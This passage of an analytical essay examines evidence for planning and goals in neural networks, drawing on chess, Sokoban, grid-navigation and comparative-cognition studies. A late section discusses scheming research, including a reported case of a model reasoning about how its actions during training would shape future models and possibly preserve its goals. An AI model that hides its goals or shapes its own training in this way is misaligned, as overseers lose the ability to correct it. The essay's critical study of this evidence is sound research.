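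The teams differ mainly in what they count as planning. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, meaning that every model they tested showed some of it, and they count a state at the last word of the first line as planning. If a model relies on that word, Ma and Rui describe it as conditioning on the rhyme. Their description seems better where the only evidence is that changing the model's activity at that word changes the rhyme. Even so, the fill-in test suggests that many models do some planning near the end of the line.

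Planning can be "universal" without models having one general mechanism for it. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry rhymes contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan one task at a time, when doing so improves their predictions enough. They also suggest that pretraining might not encourage planning much, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" still continues from the correct "an" in the text and never from its own mistake. Training a model on its own answers removes that protection and may encourage planning more.

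### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

Some of the best evidence that neural networks can learn to plan comes from game-playing networks. These networks were not trained on human writing, so they cannot have copied how people write about plans.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. In one puzzle, White has to sacrifice a knight. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then delivers checkmate by moving a rook to the square h4. If the network chooses the sacrifice by looking ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice.

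To test this, the researchers replaced the network's activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position. Across 22,500 puzzles, changing the square where White's next piece would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 in one layer, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Changing the most influential other square, excluding those directly involved in the first move or the altered position, reduced the log odds by only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%. A probe also identified White's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

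The network had solved all of these difficult puzzles, so the result does not show that it looks ahead in every position. Jenner and colleagues also left open whether it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

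Leela's network was trained to match the moves favoured by a search program that looked ahead. It learned to look ahead itself, even though it was trained only on the results of each search. Language models could learn to plan from human text in a similar way, though this isn't guaranteed.

An agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban learned to plan without such a teacher. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze, and one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied this agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. It had learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game for trying out moves. They required evidence that it forms plans, evaluates them by their consequences, and acts on them.

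Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In one example, it started on an attractive route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. By changing the internal plan, the researchers could make the agent carry out a plan they had chosen.

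This comes closer to the strong reading than any of the rhyme experiments, because the agent seems to reject a course of action that would fail. Interventions support the claim that it acts on its plans, but the evidence that it evaluates them comes mainly from examples. Sokoban also offers few ways to succeed without planning. A language model has less need to plan, because it can usually write an acceptable sentence without knowing how it will end.

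### When a network finds the right move and plays another

A plan can also affect a network's choice without determining it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the network finally chose another. Its look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, since changing the squares of future moves still affected the probability of the winning move.

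Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quieter ones. The researchers found that its later layers increasingly favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. Steering the network away from this preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Its estimate of who was winning had already favoured the correct move in 97% of these puzzles.

A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that a network did not look ahead. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies that found something similar in language models. A model's middle layers contained the right answer, but its later layers replaced it with a wrong one because of false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user.

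## Do language models have goals?

A plan needs a goal. The Sokoban agent's goal came from its training, which rewarded it for getting boxes onto targets. A language model's goal, if it has one, could come from its prompt, from post-training, or from the human-written text it learned to continue.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute a goal to a system whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour, whatever is happening inside it. The alternative is to look inside the system for a representation of the goal and check that it steers behaviour, as researchers did with the fly's goal signal. A language model could meet Dennett's standard without having such a representation steering its behaviour, because it learned from text written by people who had goals.

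### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a score. In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. Someone who assumes that the mouse moves at random will give each move a probability of 0.5. Someone who assumes that it is after the cheese but makes mistakes can give the two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The score is the average improvement in log probability:

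0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, since neither is likely to happen by chance. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. If a mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, its behaviour over ten moves is about seven times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under the random hypothesis.

Ruling out random movement is only weak evidence that a system represents its goal, though. A mouse that had only learned to turn towards a smell would get the same score as one that represented the cheese, just as a raven attracted to stones would make the same choice as one that was planning. Dennett would not ask for more evidence before attributing a goal, but anyone looking for a represented target needs evidence that rules out these simpler explanations.

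The score also depends on which target the researchers choose. A system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly that, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces. Researchers have to pick a result outside the text, and if they pick the wrong one, a system with a strong goal may get a low score.

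### Lack of a goal or lack of ability

A mouse may want the cheese and be bad at mazes. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with the formula

goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀),

where *R* is how well a model does on a task, *R*₀ is how well random choices would do, and *R*\* is how well the model would do if it made full use of its abilities. They estimated *R*\* by testing each model on the parts of the task separately. Suppose random choices give a tower 15 cm high and a model's measuring skills should get it to 17 cm. If it builds one of 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

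In one task, models were given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. Averaging four measurements would halve that error. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once.

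Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. No model performed perfectly when building towers despite random disruptions, but these two still scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their skills allowed. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results only somewhat.

The models date from early 2025 or before, so the method is now more interesting than the scores. Its main limit is that it covers only the goal in the prompt. Post-training may also have rewarded short answers, so a model that stops measuring early might be trying to keep its answer short, much as an animal saves energy. A low score could therefore reflect either weak pursuit of the prompted goal or a competing goal.

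### One behaviour, several possible goals

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even perfect knowledge of a system's past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new setting. They imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how often each of two treatments works. Doctors then consider using it for patients who also take a drug that corrects their blood pressure. The table shows two sets of beliefs the AI might hold about cause and effect.

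| Situation | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, under one set | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, under the other set | 80% | 40% |

Both sets fit all the observations so far, and both lead the AI to prefer treatment B for the original patients. But they lead to opposite choices for the new patients, even though the AI's goal stays the same.

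The AI's behaviour is harder to predict if it has learned to pursue something that merely went along with health during training. Unless researchers can assume some connection between that substitute and the intended goal, past behaviour does not constrain the AI's choices in new settings. Watching the system in more environments narrows the possibilities. When researchers know exactly what will change, they can sometimes rule out particular actions.

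Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food, or it may want to keep the cheese from another mouse. They doubt that looking inside the animal would settle the question, since different mechanisms can serve the same goal and part of the goal may lie outside the animal. For example, a mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow.

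This is a good reason to be modest about how precisely we describe a goal, but experiments can still rule out some descriptions. For example, someone could offer the mouse white cheese and a yellow block. The fly experiments similarly distinguished keeping a heading from keeping an image on one part of the eye.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not predict from a network's weights which task the network had learned. This is weak evidence against probes, because separately trained networks can arrange the same solution in different ways, and researchers usually fit a probe to the activity of a single network.

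In recordings from mice, cells tracked the animal's progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that an animal can reach a goal without representing the goal itself. If so, a search for represented goals could miss some systems that behave as if they had goals.

### A language model crossing a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, on text grids with symbols for walls, open squares, the model's position and the goal. They prompted it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it chose one step at a time with the whole grid in view.

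On 7×7 grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% on 15×15 grids. Walls reduced accuracy more than grid size did, from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was not relying on patterns tied to particular layouts.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third kind of grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key.

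Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. This explanation resembles the one that attributes the ravens' choices to learned attraction. The prompt's description of how keys and doors work may also have contributed.

#### What the probes recovered

The team trained probes to identify each square of the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. On 11×11 grids, a linear probe identified 39.1% of squares correctly and a more complex one 75.7%. The resulting map was coarse. It tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal and showed walls poorly. But even on the largest grids, the most likely positions it gave for the goal and the model were off by fewer than two steps on average.

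The whole grid was in the prompt, so we would expect the model's activity to keep some trace of it. The important question is whether the model uses the map decoded from that activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many mistakes came from a faulty map rather than the lack of a goal.

That is possible, but two of the four directions are often equally good, so a move that is wrong on the real grid will sometimes be right on an inaccurate decoded map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%), which is surprising if the decoded map guides them. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurred position to a single square. Their results improved when they allowed several candidate squares, but that also gives each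 move more chances to count as correct.

Another probe tried to read up to ten future moves at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward. Longer plans were easier to read before reasoning, but even then the probe got the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, but paths often continue in one direction, so guesses that took this into account would do better. This is weak evidence for multi-step plans, and a future move that the probe can read may not be part of a plan.

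#### An attempt to move the goal

To test whether the model used this information, the team used activation patching on pairs of 7×7 grids. The grids in each pair differed in the position of the goal or of the model and required different moves. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but patching every layer at once did.

Copying every layer's activity for the grid is equivalent to showing the model a different grid, and its behaviour had already made clear that it responds to the grid. Copying a single layer's activity may have failed because the information is spread over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues think, or because later layers recover the original information from other parts of the text. The failure therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the goal.

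No experiment has yet changed only the goal. Researchers would have to find the activity that marks one square as the goal, change it to mark another, and see whether the model heads for the new square from many starting points and around different walls. The fly's goal signal and the taxi network's position code both passed tests of this kind.

On current evidence, GPT-OSS-20B has a goal in the weak sense, because it corrects its course towards a target under a range of conditions. This conclusion rests on its behaviour, and the probes add only that the target's rough location can be read from the model's activations. There is less support for a goal in the strong sense, which requires finding new means when the usual ones fail. When the researchers hid parts of the grid, both GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model in 2025, doubled back needlessly and walked towards dead ends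 they had already seen.

### Are a model's preferences stable?

The strong reading also requires a target to persist across settings. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) describes AI systems as having emergent value systems that researchers can analyse and control. Critics of such claims doubt that a model's preferences are stable enough to count as values.

A model's values should at least be coherent. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Coherence is weak evidence of values when there are few options. Tossing a coin for each pair would give a coherent ranking 75% of the time with three options, but only about 2% of the time with six. Even a coherent ranking might be copied from people's writing, which expresses many fairly consistent preferences.

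Stability is a harder test. The ranking should stay the same when the wording, the order of the options or the model's persona changes, and the model should act on it in tasks other than answering questions. Some evidence from small models suggests that their rankings are not stable. Changing the persona changed what most of the marshmallow agents did, and Qwen3-4B's choice between two sums of money depended mainly on which came first.

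Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They acknowledge that coding agents break a large task into parts, run tests and try again when a plan fails, and that it is natural to describe this in terms of what the agent wants. But the user sets the agent's goal, and each session begins without memory of earlier ones. They cite Raphaël Millière's argument that post-training produces only shallow tendencies, which depend heavily on the prompt. They conclude that it is still an open question whether language models have robust dispositions to act.

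One reply to the problem of instability is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals. This fits the evidence well, but it gives up the persistence that the strong reading requires. Another reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the varied answers. But almost any answer could be an attempt to please somebody, so this hypothesis predicts little unless researchers say in advance which answers would count against it.

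The best evidence for a stable trait may be that the models Everitt and colleagues tested ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. However, the study measured how fully a model pursues whatever goal it is given, and a model could do that very fully without having any goals of its own.

### Signing apes and scheming machines

In AI research, scheming means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare claims that AI systems scheme with earlier claims that apes had learned language.

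In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams taught chimpanzees signs from American Sign Language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She might have invented a name for the swan, or she might have named the water and the bird separately, and we can't tell which from a single episode. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that his chimpanzee, Nim, was making sentences. When he studied video recordings, he found that Nim was often repeating his teachers' signs, and that Nim's longer strings of signs added little to the shorter ones.

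Arghal and colleagues cite Summerfield's paper for the view that the evidence of scheming is limited, often anecdotal, and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses, controls or knowledge of the mechanism. Anyone who reads thousands of transcripts will find a few alarming ones. To interpret them, we need to know how often such behaviour occurs, and how often it occurs when the model would gain nothing by it. A prompt that tells a model to pursue some goal no matter what may also elicit the behaviour, as Nim's teachers elicited many of his signs.

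The description of a result can also assume a goal that the experiment was supposed to test for. "The model lied to protect itself" does this, whereas "the model gave a false answer after reading that it would be replaced" does not. Calling a raven's choice "planning" from the start is the same mistake. Rajcic and Søgaard add that people who interpret a model's written reasoning rely on their own judgement, and that artificial scenarios may be a poor guide to what happens in real use.

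These criticisms concern the quality of the evidence and don't show that models don't scheme. The evidence is easier to improve than it was with apes, because researchers can rerun a model from the same point as often as they like, changing one detail each time. Terrace could not repeat one of Nim's lessons exactly with a single sign removed.

### A model that reasons about its own training

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, published a case in October 2026 that is worth judging by these standards. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe reading transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and noticing that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. For example, it sometimes considered whether a bad action now might be reinforced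 and become more likely later, or what kind of agent it wanted to be.

Højmark and Newman had not tried to elicit this, and the scenarios did not mention training or future models. This avoids one of the problems with the ape studies, because the prompts had not suggested the idea. In their examples, the model appeared to think its developers intended the goals it was protecting. Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could preserve goals that nobody intended.

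Such statements alone are weak evidence of a lasting goal. People have written a lot about how training shapes AI systems and about models that might resist it, so a model could produce this kind of reasoning by imitating that writing. The mimicry argument applies here as it does to talk of feelings.

Copying may not be the whole explanation, however. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning developed from elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards results. OpenAI has described such reasoning in one of its own models, and found it hard to tell whether that model thought it was in training. If Højmark and Newman are right, training may still have strengthened a habit of thinking about how answers are scored, rather than a goal that the model carries from one situation to the next.

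Even copied reasoning can affect what a model does. Later steps depend on the reasoning trace, so a sentence about what kind of agent to be could influence the rest of the run. To test this, researchers could restart the run many times from just before that sentence, keeping it in some runs and replacing it with a neutral one in others, and compare the actions that follow. If the actions don't differ, the sentence probably didn't influence them.

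If the actions did change, the sentence influenced them in that run, but researchers would still need to test whether the same target appears in very different situations. Testing versions of the model saved at different stages of training would also show whether the reasoning was there before reinforcement learning began.

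## How should behaviour and mechanism be weighed when there is no common ancestor?

Shared ancestry with humans is no help in judging a language model and little help with an octopus, so researchers have to rely on what each one does and what they can find inside it. *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) calls the basic difficulty a many-to-one mapping problem, because many different processes can produce the same behaviour. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have worked on this problem for over a century, and most of their methods also suit machines.

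### Testing for errors as well as success

Taylor and colleagues distinguish success testing, which measures whether an animal solves a problem, from signature testing, which looks for the errors, biases and limits that a particular process would produce. Two processes can solve the same problems but fail in different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, a signature can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many hypotheses it rules out.

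Some New Caledonian crows that have learned to push down a platform with their beaks to get food will then drop stones onto it through a tube, without being trained to. A crow that does this might understand that a falling object exerts force, or it might have learned only that something has to touch the platform. To tell these explanations apart, Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?*, put ten blocks around the tube, five weighing 15 grams and five weighing 1 gram. Only the heavy blocks could collapse the platform, so a crow that understood force should have preferred them.

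Only two of the twelve crows dropped any blocks. One dropped a light block once and gave up. The other got the food in ten trials, but dropped 22 light blocks and 12 heavy ones along the way. The team then trained the other eleven crows to drop stones, and they chose a heavy block first in 125 of 140 trials. Crows can therefore tell the blocks apart, and they use the difference once they have some experience of dropping things. A test that recorded only success would have shown that one crow solved the problem, but it would have missed her errors, which are good evidence that she did not use an understanding of force. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from one bird.

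Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, compared the errors of 54 openly available language models with those of people on 13 psychological tasks. In one task, the 2-back, the subject sees a series of letters and reports when a letter matches the one two places earlier. Both people and models are more likely to report a false match if the letter appeared recently in another position. But the models also reported matches for 32.8% of ordinary letters that didn't match, compared with 7.1% for people. Hou and colleagues conclude that the shared effect does not establish a shared mechanism. The errors also don't prove that the models can't keep track of letters, since earlier research found that models sometimes fail this task because they misunderstand it.

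### Recommendations for testing AI

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wants AI researchers to adopt the methods that psychologists use with animals and babies. Her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, recommends that researchers watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, control for other ways of getting the right answer, vary the problems, investigate mechanisms, separate ability from performance, and study failures.

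Her standard example of a control is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. An investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans could answer only if he could see the questioner's face and the questioner knew the answer. Hans had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed.

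A single control experiment seldom settles how to interpret a behaviour. In 2007 researchers reported that babies who had watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down usually reached for the helper. Another team noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the babies showed no preference. The first team's lead author replied that the new puppet shows had made the climber's goal harder to recognise. In 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks such exchanges are too rare in AI research, where reviewers tend to dismiss repeat experiments as lacking novelty.

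In one of Mitchell's case studies, her group tested OpenAI's o3, Claude and Gemini on ConceptARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour. The researchers also asked for the rule in words. When the models produced the correct grid, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' other rules relied on the numbers that stood for the colours, which people looking at the coloured grids never saw.

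A score for correct grids would have hidden this difference. But a rule based on the numbers could still be a real rule, though a less useful one. Researchers could test whether a model relied on the numbers' numerical properties by assigning the numbers to different colours, since such a model should then start to fail. The models also may not have used the rules they stated. Mitchell's evidence is that the stated rules almost always matched the grids the models had produced, but this would also be true if a model produced the grid first and then described it. The models are from 2025, so the scores are probably out of date.

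*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) recommends checking each experiment for two faults: failing to rule out other explanations of success, and ignoring the constraints of the system under test. An example of the second fault comes from research on dogs. Experimenters hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there, and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly at finding the reward, and early researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container had distracted them, and other tests suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

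Language models have had a similar problem with large numbers. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, while the tokenizer may split a longer one in awkward places. Voudouris and colleagues report that models get much better at arithmetic when researchers reduce this problem.

### Two errors that favour humans

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, base their argument on the distinction between competence, a system's capacity to do a task under ideal conditions, and performance, how well it does on a particular occasion. The two can differ, as when a student does well only by cheating or a competent student does badly because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers readily apply this distinction when a language model succeeds but often forget it when a model fails.

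Auxiliary oversight is the mistake of taking a failure as proof of incapacity when something incidental caused it. For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each. Models often do better on the second test, because the first also requires an explicit judgement about grammar.

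Unequal test conditions can distort comparisons between people and language models. In one study, people outperformed language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A model may also fail because it has no room to write out its working, or because one process inside the network interferes with another. Small networks that learn a general method of addition sometimes keep giving wrong answers until they lose the answers they memorised earlier. Leela's chess network failed in much the same way when it found winning sacrifices in its middle layers but then played safer moves.

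The other mistake, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a working strategy because it is not the human one. A network that adds numbers by an unfamiliar method can still be competent at addition. Millière and Rathkopf judge competence by whether the method is general. A giant table of memorised sums would not count, because it would fail on any sum it didn't contain.

One objection is that human thinking is the right standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learned from people. Human thinking is a reasonable starting point for the search, but it shouldn't define what researchers are looking for. If the definition of planning required nerve cells, for example, no experiment on a language model could help determine whether it plans.

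This is right, but generality alone does not establish every claim. A model might have a very general way of finding rhymes and still choose each one only when it reaches the end of the line. It would be competent at rhyming, but denying that it plans would not be chauvinism, because planning by definition requires representing a later outcome.

### The opposite error

Both of these mistakes lead people to underestimate a system, whereas anthropomorphism leads them to overestimate it, as they did with Clever Hans. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of networks that recognise objects in photographs, sometimes more accurately than people. Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice can make the networks' accuracy collapse, because many of them rely on textures and other superficial patterns.

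Researchers who look inside a system can still be tempted to overestimate how humanlike it is. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers may find a humanlike feature in a network's activity that contributes little to what the network does.

The idea of competence also makes it easy to excuse any failure, as a dispute over letter puzzles shows. In a typical puzzle, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver has to change *pqrs* in the same way. One team reported that GPT-3 did about as well as people on such puzzles. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then rewrote them with a rearranged alphabet. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse. The first team replied that the new puzzles required counting along the alphabet, which those models did badly and which had nothing to do with analogy.

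That reply is reasonable only if someone can test it. If counting is the obstacle, a model that can use a small program to count should recover most of its score. If it doesn't, the failure is evidence against a general ability to make analogies. Research on apes has benefited from this kind of test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that psychologists blamed some of chimpanzees' early failures at mind-reading on unnatural experiments. They then designed more natural ones, including the contests over hidden food, which could have shown that explanation to be wrong.

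### Combining the evidence

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model plans its rhymes, choosing earlier words to suit a later one. They start with odds of 1 to 4 that it does, a probability of 20%. Each new result multiplies the odds by

Pr(result | the model plans) / Pr(result | the model does not plan).

Good rhymes are 1.5 times as probable if the model plans as if it does not. The ratio is low because a model can also rhyme well by looking for a suitable word only when it reaches the end of the line. A successful probe for the coming rhyme also has a ratio of 1.5, since the probe might be detecting a record of the previous line's sound. Finally, the researchers intervene on the supposed plan and check whether the words before the rhyme change to suit a new rhyme. If the probability of such a change is 0.70 when the model plans and 0.05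 when it does not, the ratio is 14.

| Evidence so far | Ratio for the new result | Odds of planning | Probability of planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Good rhymes | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Good rhymes and a successful probe | 1.5 | 0.56 | 36% |
| The same, and the intervention works | 14 | 7.9 | 89% |
| The same, but the intervention fails | 0.32 | 0.18 | 15% |

The ratio for a failed intervention is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. A failure therefore leaves planning less probable than it was at the start, despite the good rhymes and the successful probe.

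An intervention is much weaker evidence of planning if a model that doesn't plan would usually pass it. For example, if only the activity at the end of the first line were changed, a model that simply remembers the sound might produce the new rhyme with probability 0.60. The ratio would then be about 1.2, and the final probability of planning only 40%. A behavioural result would count for as much as the intervention if it were 14 times as probable with planning as without it, and signature testing is a way to look for such results.

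#### Are the results independent?

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the results are independent once we know whether the model plans. Among models that don't plan, those that rhyme well should be no more likely than the rest to pass the probe test. This is doubtful, because a model that keeps a clear record of the first line's sound will probably rhyme well, and the probe can read the same record. If the two results always went together, the probe would add no evidence and the final probability would be 84%.

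The error can become much larger when researchers repeat a test. Counting each of ten good couplets as a factor of 1.5 would multiply the odds by 58, about four times as much as the intervention does. But all ten could come from the same memory for sounds, in which case they might deserve little more weight than one.

#### What a relative would add

The starting probability is the least certain part of the calculation. Someone who began at 5% would end at 62% after the same three successes. With animals, kinship can help to set the starting probability, as in Sober's argument. For example, knowing that a close relative plans might raise it from 20% to 50%.

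| Evidence | No known relative | Close relative that plans |
|---|---|---|
| Good rhymes and a successful probe | 36% | 69% |
| The same, and the intervention works | 89% | 97% |
| The same, but the intervention fails | 15% | 42% |

Knowing about a relative helps most when the other evidence is weak and much less after a successful intervention, so the lack of kinship between people and language models is less of a handicap than it first appears. Some models also have close relatives among other models. Two assistants trained from the same pretrained network started from the same weights, so finding that one plans is a good reason to raise the odds that the other does too.

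### What an intervention can miss

The figure of 0.05 may be too optimistic. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common kinds of intervention push a network into states it would not reach on its own. Some interventions are also large. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who studied the rabbit couplet, multiplied some features by up to 15.

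Even copying a natural value can produce an unnatural state. Suppose two numbers describe a network's activity, and its natural states all lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 around zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the edge of the circle. If researchers copy the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1), they get (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. But an unnatural state may also activate pathways that the network does not normally use. If those pathways produce the expected behaviour, the researchers will think they have confirmed their hypothesis. The altered state could also affect behaviour in situations that nobody tested. Grant and colleagues demonstrated these problems in small artificial examples, but stress that an unnatural state doesn't by itself make a study's conclusion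 wrong. In the rhyming example, if such pathways raised the chance of a misleading success from 5% to 20%, the final probability would fall from 89% to 66%.

Researchers can reduce the risk by measuring how far the altered states are from natural ones. Grant and colleagues also added a penalty for unnatural states to a method that learns where to intervene. In a language model with seven billion weights, the penalty made the altered states more natural, and the intervention worked as well as before. Researchers can also check whether a circuit sustains an altered state by itself, as the fly's compass sustained Kim's artificial bump after the laser was off.

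Grant and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Sutter and others that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough method can match almost any proposed algorithm to a network. A successful intervention with such a method would be weak evidence for the particular algorithm researchers proposed. As with powerful probes, the remedy is to use simpler methods and test them on new cases.

Even a sound result may apply only to a narrow task. The 89% in the example is the probability that the model plans rhymes, and it would be a mistake to apply it to planning a proof or a business. Psychologists often find that tests with the same label measure different things. *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* describes a study of 200 pheasant chicks that found no consistent individual differences in problem-solving across three foraging tasks. Hou and colleagues sorted their 13 tasks into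 groups such as working memory and social reasoning. A model's scores on the other tasks in a group predicted its score on a new task no more reliably than its scores on a random group of tasks did.

Researchers also have to decide whether the mechanism they have found counts as a plan or a goal. Maar's team disagrees with Ma and Rui about this even where their results match, so repeating the intervention would not settle it. They would first have to agree on what a plan must do, for instance affect the words leading up to the rhyme, and then test for that.
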